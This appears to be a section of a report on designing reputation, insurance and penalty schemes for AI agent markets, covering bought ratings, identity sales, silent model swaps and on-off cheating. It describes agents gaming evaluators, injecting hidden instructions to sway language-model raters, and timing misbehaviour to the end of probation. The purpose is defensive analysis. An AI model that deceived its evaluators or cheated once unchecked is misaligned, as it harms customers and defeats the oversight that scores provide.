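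Insurance can cover losses beyond the price of the job. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a provider writes a promise as a rule that a computer can check, such as "email only the people on this list", and deposits a reserve. Software records the agent's actions and stores fingerprints of the log on a blockchain, so that later changes are detectable. A customer who finds a violation files a claim and posts a small bond, and an independent verifier checks the log against the rule. If the verifier confirms the violation, the customer gets a fixed payout from the reserve. Otherwise, the customer gets nothing and the provider keeps the bond. A provider that doesn't produce a log matching the fingerprints within three days loses automatically.

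Hua and colleagues tested the checks on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. The checks found a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% after changes that made some of the agents record more, such as each approval by the user. The checks raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 clean runs before the changes and 7.4% after. In one case, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address, but the check flagged the email because the address wasn't on the formal list.

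A false alarm rate of 7.4% is too high for large payouts. If each payout equalled the value handled and every false alarm led to a claim, an honest provider would pay out 7.4% of its volume, more than the 6% fee in the earlier example. Providers could avoid much of this by promising only what they can clearly prove from their logs. Requiring a customer bond of about 8% of the payout also helps, because it makes filing claims blindly against honest work unprofitable if 7.4% of them succeed. The bond won't deter a customer who can run the check first and file only the claims that will succeed, or one who tricks the agent into breaking its promise.

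A reserve may also be much smaller than the harm. A reserve of 1 ETH pays for only ten claims of 0.1 ETH, and customers who file later have to wait for new deposits. Hua and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could pose as a customer, deliberately trigger violations and drain its own reserve before real victims file. The provider's only penalty would be a worse reputation, which would do little to deter one that is about to exploit its good score anyway.

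A shared pool doesn't depend on one provider's reserve. *AgentCity* (2026) funds one with a levy on all task rewards (1% in its example) and half of the stakes it seizes. A human adjudicator has to approve every payout, which protects the pool from false claims but makes small claims uneconomic. Whoever decides on seizures shouldn't benefit from the pool, since each seizure adds to it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests leaving the decision to an independent AI overseer. That overseer would need to be tested on accidents that were nobody's fault, because the language model in Du and Chen's simulations always blamed someone.

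### Comparing the costs

The table compares these protections for an honest newcomer that wants to handle $100 per period and keeps $6 of it.

| Protection | Cost to the newcomer | Harm from a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bond of 30% | $30 locked up, costing $0.90 per period | Loses $30, or five periods' fees |
| Limit of $10 per period | Earns $0.60 per period instead of $6 until the limit rises | Stays on small jobs for longer |
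| AgentValve entry | $100, non-refundable | Loses trust equal to the disputed payment, but no cash |
| Escrow | Waits for payment; someone pays the evaluator | Loses the payment for one job |
| Own insurance reserve | Locks up at least one payout | Loses one payout |
| Shared pool with a 1% levy | $0.06 per period | All members share the cost of a wrongful payout |

Bonds cost a newcomer with savings very little but do the most immediate harm when someone makes a mistake. Simple exposure limits slow every newcomer down but take no money from anyone. It makes sense to rely on limits where evidence is weak and to seize bonds only for provable misconduct. Newcomers could also choose between posting a bond to get larger jobs sooner and starting small without one.

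A low limit on exposure is enough for purchases of one-cent data. Escrow suits medium-sized jobs whose results someone can check. An agent that handles clients' money needs both a bond and a limit on the total it holds. These protections are inadequate when an agent audits a contract that holds $10 million, because it could hide a flaw, exploit it later, and steal far more than its fee or any bond it is likely to post. The client would do better to hire a second, independent auditor and insist on a verified operator it can sue.

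## How operators and agents can game recovery

A penalised operator can regain trust by meeting the recovery rule's requirements or by taking a shortcut. Operators and agents have different shortcuts because they control different things. An operator holds the keys and the money and chooses the model, so it can buy a clean record or swap the model behind one. A running agent controls which jobs it accepts, how carefully it does them and what it writes to the people who rate it.

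### Buying a good record

An operator with a bad record can skip both recovery and newcomer dues by buying someone else's identity. ERC-8004 makes this easy, since each identity is a token that the owner can transfer with its ratings intact. Xiong and colleagues explain that a transfer clears the agent's payout address, and that the new owner must prove control of another address before setting it.

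*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers can't see when a name changes hands, there is always a market for names, and some bad firms always buy good names. If only good firms bought them, a good name would attract so much business that bad firms would want one too.

In the example market, an established identity is worth 100 and a new one 74, so a buyer should pay up to 26 for an established one. But an operator that is closing down may accept much less, because its identity would otherwise earn it nothing. If enough such sellers push the price down to 5, a cheat can replace a ruined identity with an established one at that price, and the largest penalty a score can impose falls from 26 to 5.

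There is a case for allowing these sales. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* shows that owners near the end of their careers keep working hard if they can sell their firm's good name. Making changes of ownership public can destroy that market and remove some of the incentive. In the model in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008), however, firms that can sell their names earn smaller rewards for good work while they are active, and everyone is worse off if people value the present more than the future. Banning the trade helps when entering the market is expensive.

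For agents, disclosing a change of owner seems the better choice, because a bond can replace the incentive that disclosure removes. If the market returns the bond some time after an agent's last job, a retiring operator has a reason to behave until the end. After a sale, the market could show the old and new owners' results separately and apply a newcomer's exposure limit until the new owner has a record. A reputable company that buys a rival could avoid the low limit by verifying its identity and posting a bond.

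A public transfer doesn't prove a sale. Xiong and colleagues found that the registration account of one platform, Execution Market, had transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses, which looks like a platform handing identities to its users. Some sales would also leave no public trace. An operator can sell the private key, although the buyer then has to trust the seller not to keep a copy. It can also sell the company that owns the token, so a market that relies on verified operators has to check periodically who owns those operators.

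### Sacrificing one identity to protect the others

An operator with several agents can let one take the blame. Salehi-Abari and White's *DART* describes groups of colluding agents in which one or more members sacrifice their reputations to benefit the rest. Some of these groups use "enticer" agents, which act like the spies in the EigenTrust simulations.

This tactic works when penalties apply to one identity at a time. The operator can prepare by running a spare agent that works at cost until it has served its dues, while the main agent keeps earning. If the spare can take over the main agent's customers, the operator loses little when the market bans the main agent. Dues therefore deter such an operator much less than one would expect from the figure of 26.

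Recording misconduct against the operator prevents it from escaping a penalty by switching to a spare agent, provided that the market can tell which agents belong to the same operator. An operator can still hide the connection by registering the spare through a friend or a second company.

### Chameleon trucking firms

Firms can escape a bad record even where registration is mandatory. In the United States, every interstate trucking company needs a number from the federal safety regulator, yet some with bad safety records, known in the industry as chameleon carriers, close and register again under another name.

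GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the regulator didn't know how many carriers had re-registered under new identities to evade enforcement. Counting them would have required it to investigate tens of thousands of new applicants a year and complete a legal process for some of the suspects. It vetted only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants in 2010, according to the trade magazine CCJ.

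GAO tried a cheaper method. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an algorithm looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier carrier with a reason to hide, such as a history of safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. About 18% of them had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Crashes involving these carriers killed 217 people and injured 3,561 between 2005 and 2010.

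A match is only grounds for suspicion. A regulator that refused every matching applicant would have turned away more than four firms without a severe crash for every firm that had one. Some of the firms without a severe crash were probably chameleons that had been lucky, and others may have been honest firms that had taken over an old address or phone number.

Lawmakers are still trying to stop chameleon carriers. *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (FleetOwner, 2026) describes a bill that would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compares it with the SAFE Act, a second bill that takes a different approach to detecting repeat offenders. Immediate inactivation would stop a dangerous firm sooner, but a mistaken match would also close an honest firm before it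 could defend itself.

This problem will probably be harder in agent markets. A trucking firm can't easily replace its vehicles, drivers and yard, but an operator can change an agent's payment address, server and writing style in an afternoon. Honest operators who use the same model and hosting service may also look alike. When a new agent matches a penalized one, the market should therefore check it more closely and set a low exposure limit. It should carry the old penalty over to the new name only if there is strong evidence of common ownership.

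### Replacing the model without saying so

An operator can also keep a trusted identity and quietly switch the agent to a cheaper model. The ERC-8004 registry publishes an event when an owner points an identity to a different registration file, but not when the server at the same address starts sending requests to another model.

A complete switch to a cheap model is fairly easy to notice. If the failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the CUSUM test with a limit of 73 takes about 69 tasks to suspend the agent. But if the operator sends only a quarter of the jobs to the cheap model, the overall failure rate is 4%, and the same test suspends the agent only about once every 700 tasks. The operator can make suspension even less likely by sending the cheap model's work to customers who rarely check what they receive.

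A market can respond by slipping test jobs with known answers into an agent's normal work. About 50 test jobs would usually be enough to expose the cheap model if it did all the work, but many more would be needed if it did only a quarter. Secure hardware can confirm directly which model ran, but many operators rent their models from another company, which would have to provide the proof.

Neither method shows who made the change. A model provider may update its system without telling its customers, so an operator can honestly declare one model and deliver another. The market should record the lower quality either way, but treat the change as misconduct only if the operator knew about it.

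### Burying a bad record under bought ratings

In the earlier example, an agent with a beta score of 0.90 needed about 520 good outcomes in a row to reach 0.95. Inventing 520 ratings would cost about $1.40 at the median fee on Base.

People bought ratings long before software could post them. A university release, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), describes Jennifer Brown and John Morgan's study of eBay listings that seemed to exist only to produce feedback. Between June and December 2005, 526 sellers posted 6,526 such listings, more than 80% of them at a fixed price of one cent. After eBay's fees, the seller lost 29 cents on each one-cent sale. Brown and Morgan paid one cent for a three-page guide that advised buying 100 nearly worthless items to get a score of 100 within days.

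One seller posted 304 of these one-cent offers at a total loss of $87.64. With a score of 598, the seller then listed plots of land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. None of the land deals brought a positive rating. The release doesn't report what happened to the buyers, but they couldn't have learned anything about the land from feedback on one-cent items.

A trader can also build a record by buying instead of selling. An early version of the eBay study by Cabral and Hortacsu predicted that better sellers gain the most from collecting favourable feedback as buyers first, and found evidence broadly consistent with its model. An agent that has paid on time for 500 files has shown only that it can pay, so markets should keep its record as a buyer separate from its record as a seller.

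The best measurements of the effect of bought ratings come from Amazon. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, tracked about 1,500 products that research assistants found in private Facebook groups where sellers recruited fake reviewers. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and began to fall after two weeks. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Sellers often cut prices or advertised at the same time, so He and colleagues compared them with sellers who happened to recruit just before or during a mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They concluded that the fake reviews themselves improved sales rank by about 16%.

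Sherry He and colleagues concluded that the sellers who bought reviews mostly sold poor products. Within eight weeks after the sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, their products' ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and one-star reviews became more common, especially for young products. Ratings should have stayed high if the buyers were high-quality sellers advertising good products, as some economists had argued they might be.

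Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already gained from them. A market could avoid this delay by giving ratings from unknown customers little weight until it has checked them. It could also display proven failures separately so that good ratings can't dilute them.

Punishing an agent just because someone bought ratings for it would be risky, since a competitor could spend $1.40 on fake praise for a rival and then report the rival. Ignoring the bought ratings is safe whoever paid for them, but a penalty should require evidence that the agent's own operator paid.

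### Cheap jobs before a valuable one

Agents can exploit the same weakness through real work. Suppose an agent cheats on one of four $100 audits, which gives it a 75% success rate. It then sells one-cent files, none of them defective, until the rate reaches 99%.

| Rule | Good work needed to get from 75% to 99% |
|---|---|
| Every job counts equally | 96 one-cent sales, worth 96 cents |
| Jobs count in proportion to their price | $9,600 of work, or 960,000 one-cent sales |
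| The audit score counts only audits | 96 successful audits |

If a reputation score counts every job equally, an agent can hide a failed $100 audit with less than a dollar's worth of sales. Weighting each job by its price makes hiding the failure ten thousand times more expensive for an agent that has to find real customers.

Weighting by price, however, makes recovery cheaper for an operator that pays itself. Under the equal rule, it has to fake 96 sales, which costs about $1.90 in payment and rating fees at the averages given earlier. Under the price rule, it can pay itself $9,600 once for about two cents in fees. Price should therefore count only when the customer is independent of the operator.

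Price is also a poor measure of the harm an agent can do. An audit that costs $100 may protect a contract that holds $10 million. A better weight is the amount the customer entrusted to the agent, if somebody can verify it.

Chishti and colleagues propose separate records for each kind of work, which would avoid much of the problem. Even if the debugging specialist in their example also had ten security audits checked only by automated scanners, these would count for less than its rival's 30 expert-reviewed audits. The market could turn the specialist down or ask it for a larger deposit.

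One unlucky failure can still keep an honest auditor's score low for a long time, because records for rare and valuable work are short. An agent can also still do several small audits well and then cheat on a large one. An exposure limit based on the largest job the agent has completed would make this slower and more expensive.

### Alternating good and bad conduct

Some cheats exploit recovery repeatedly. The "con man" in DART is honest in several dealings, cheats on a risky one, rebuilds the victim's trust and cheats again. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this kind of behaviour an on-off attack and notes that it can be hard to detect quickly.

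The CUSUM test alone is vulnerable to repeated short bursts of cheating. If an agent cheats for only 50 tasks, its total will often stay below the limit of 73. After that, 73 successes in a row bring the total back to zero, and the agent can cheat again.

A long window catches this pattern. An agent that repeats it fails about 52 in 1,000 tasks overall, well above the alarm level of 34 used earlier. To keep its average below that level, it could cheat on no more than about 17% of its tasks. Using both tests limits alternation but doesn't prevent it.

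Weighting ratings by the rater's own reputation is not enough to prevent gaming either. *Applicability of Trust Management Algorithm in C2C services* (2023) simulated six kinds of fraud against EigenTrust, which weights ratings this way, in consumer-to-consumer markets. Attackers behaved normally for the first 50 transactions. Their scores eventually fell in two simple attacks, jumped and stayed high in two complex ones, and kept rising and falling in the other two.

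Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, designed a score for alternating cheats in 2005. It combines the latest period's average rating R with the average over earlier periods, H, and the change between them, D = R − H:

score = αR + βH + γD.

The weight γ is smaller when conduct improves than when it gets worse. In one of the paper's settings, α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and γ is 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. An agent with a perfect history that cheats everyone for one period drops from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent with an entirely bad remembered history that then behaves perfectly for one period rises from 0 to only 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

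The history H can also give extra weight to bad periods. Srivatsa and colleagues suggest weighting each period by 1/R, which makes H the harmonic mean of the past ratings. Four perfect periods and one at 0.5 then give an H of 0.83 instead of 0.90. A single period close to zero would pull H close to zero, so a market that used this rule would need a minimum value for R. Without one, a single bad period could ruin an honest agent's reputation for as long as H included it.

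One test of the score used a simulated network of 1,024 participants, some of which switched between good and bad conduct every ten time units. The test measured a cheat's loss as the average of its conduct minus its score. This loss is high if the cheat has to behave well for a long time before its score recovers, and low if it can benefit from a good score while behaving badly.

| Periods the score remembers | Cost to the cheat, relative to ten periods |
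|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.02 |

Under a score without these defences, the measured burden on the cheat was close to zero. The jump at 15 periods occurs because the memory then outlasts the cheat's cycle. Memory may not explain all of the jump, since the 15-period setting also gave history slightly more weight than the five-period one. The measure doesn't include money, so we can't tell from it whether cheating stopped being profitable.

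A cheat that knows how many periods the score covers can switch between good and bad behavior at exactly that interval. Srivatsa and colleagues found that regular switching took less effort than switching at random times or changing behavior gradually. Their remedy is to keep a much longer history, with older periods stored in less detail. The latest period is kept separately, and the earlier ones are averaged over the next two, the next four and so on, so eight numbers cover about 256 periods. A cheat can still outwait this longer history, but it has to behave well for far longer.

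Slow dispute resolution helps agents that alternate between honest behavior and cheating. When Srivatsa and colleagues delayed rulings by 5% of the length of the system's memory, the cost to the cheat fell by 10%. A 30% delay reduced it by about a third. A market that remembers 100 periods should therefore try to settle complaints within five.

Keeping the exact memory length secret would make it harder to time cheating, but also harder for penalised agents to check their scores. Publishing several scores with different memory lengths seems better, since an agent that cheated will still have a mark on its longer record after the shorter one clears.

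### Behaving well only on probation

A cheat can behave well throughout the 50-job trial, because it can count the jobs and knows when its probation ends.

Random checks after probation are the natural answer, and they can be infrequent when the faults are small. Suppose skimping on a job doubles an agent's profit on that job, a gain of 0.02 of a period's profit. Under the limit of five failures, a 20-period suspension costs the agent about 17 periods' profit. If a check always reveals skimping, checking one job in 800 is enough to make skimping unprofitable. An honest agent that fails 2% of its checks would wrongly lose its standing about once every 40,000 jobs.

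For a fraud that brings in five periods' profit, the market would have to check about 29% of the jobs where such a fraud is possible. Occasional spot checks are therefore enough for small jobs, but large jobs need a check nearly every time or a second safeguard such as a bond.

As with retests, the agent must not be able to recognise a check. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents may fit themselves to known tests and pass without being competent, and they recommend generating new test tasks as needed. This works well for code and data, where software can keep producing variations, but new tasks are harder to generate for work such as legal opinions or market reports.

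### Persuading the raters

ERC-8004 lets clients revoke their own ratings, which gives a penalised agent a reason to ask them to. It might offer a refund, send repeated messages or threaten to leave a bad rating in return. Software can do this to every unhappy client at almost no cost, and can keep at it longer than a human seller on eBay could.

When the rater is a language model, a seller can try to sway it through the submitted work, for example by including a confident account of all the tests the work has passed or a hidden instruction to give full marks. A market can reduce this risk by having the rater run fixed tests first and by keeping the seller's messages away from the model that gives the score. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning raters at random to counter collusion, which would also stop the seller from tailoring its messages to a particular rater.

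A rater may have a legitimate reason to change their mind, for instance after an agent repairs a faulty file. The market can credit the repair, as it would compensation, but leave the negative rating in place.

### Do language-model agents do this without instructions?

The evidence for these tactics comes from both human behavior and simulations. People chose to buy feedback on eBay and reviews for Amazon products, while the alternating cheats in TrustGuard followed a pattern that the researchers had programmed. Those simulations reveal weak points in a score but don't show whether an agent would find them by itself.

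The 2026 data from ERC-8004 show coordinated ratings on a large scale, but they don't show whether a person wrote a script to post the ratings or a language model decided to post them, because the blockchain identifies whoever posted a rating only by account.

Chishti and colleagues cite experiments by Niu and colleagues in which systems of several language models learned deceptive behaviour that manipulated their evaluators. This matters for markets in which evaluators award the ratings. Gaming recovery requires a longer plan than deceiving an evaluator about the current job, because the agent has to accept a lower profit on many jobs to rebuild its score before it can profit from cheating on a later one.

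Some gaming is unplanned. If developers train a model on tasks where only the test result counts, it may learn to pass tests but do poorly on whatever they don't measure. An agent built on it would look reliable on checked jobs and fail on unchecked ones, much as a deliberate cheat would. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. Markets can also judge agents by behaviour and effects when protecting customers, though an operator's intent should still matter for a permanent penalty.

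The more worrying possibility is an agent that reads the published scoring rule, works out that its probation ends after three more jobs, and waits until then to misbehave. This scenario is hypothetical, but researchers could test it directly by giving an agent a memory, a goal of earning money and an accurate description of the scoring rule, without suggesting that it cheat. Probation would end at a known point in some runs and at a random point in others. If the agent's work got worse right after probation ended in the first group but not in the second, the timing of probation would be the likely cause. The same design could compare low-value jobs with high-value ones.

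A good result for one model wouldn't show that the next model would also do well, and an operator's instructions might change the result. Markets would have to repeat such tests on the agents they admit.

### Whom a score can deter

A score deters misconduct when the party that decides how to behave also bears the loss from a lower score, which isn't true of many agents. For example, if an operator starts a new copy for each job and keeps all the earnings, a lower score next week doesn't affect the copy that did the work.

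The operator loses money, and it can respond by choosing another model, rewriting the instructions or checking the work before delivery. A score can therefore improve an agent's conduct even if the agent never responds to it, just as fines for unsafe trucks lead to better brakes. This works only if the operator can find the fault. If a model cheats only on rare, valuable jobs, even a diligent operator may miss it in testing. Suspending the agent still protects customers, but only after the first loss, so exposure limits have to provide most of the protection.

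An agent with no earnings of its own can still respond to its score if its instructions or training give it a goal that the score affects. Lack of memory is also weak protection against timed cheating, because ERC-8004 records are public and a fresh copy that can search the web could look up its own history and find out that it is on probation.

Giving agents lasting memories and money of their own, as in the A-corp proposal by Arbel and colleagues, would make penalties matter more to them. It would also let them plan an alternating strategy. A market designed to deter agents directly is therefore likely to face more attempts to game its rules.

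When an agent cheats without being told to, the incident belongs on that version's record, like any other fault. It also belongs on the operator's misconduct record if the operator knew about the behaviour or ignored earlier warnings, but not otherwise. Dishonest operators will always blame the model. That excuse is no longer convincing if an operator's agents keep cheating after it has changed models twice, while other operators' agents on those models don't cheat.
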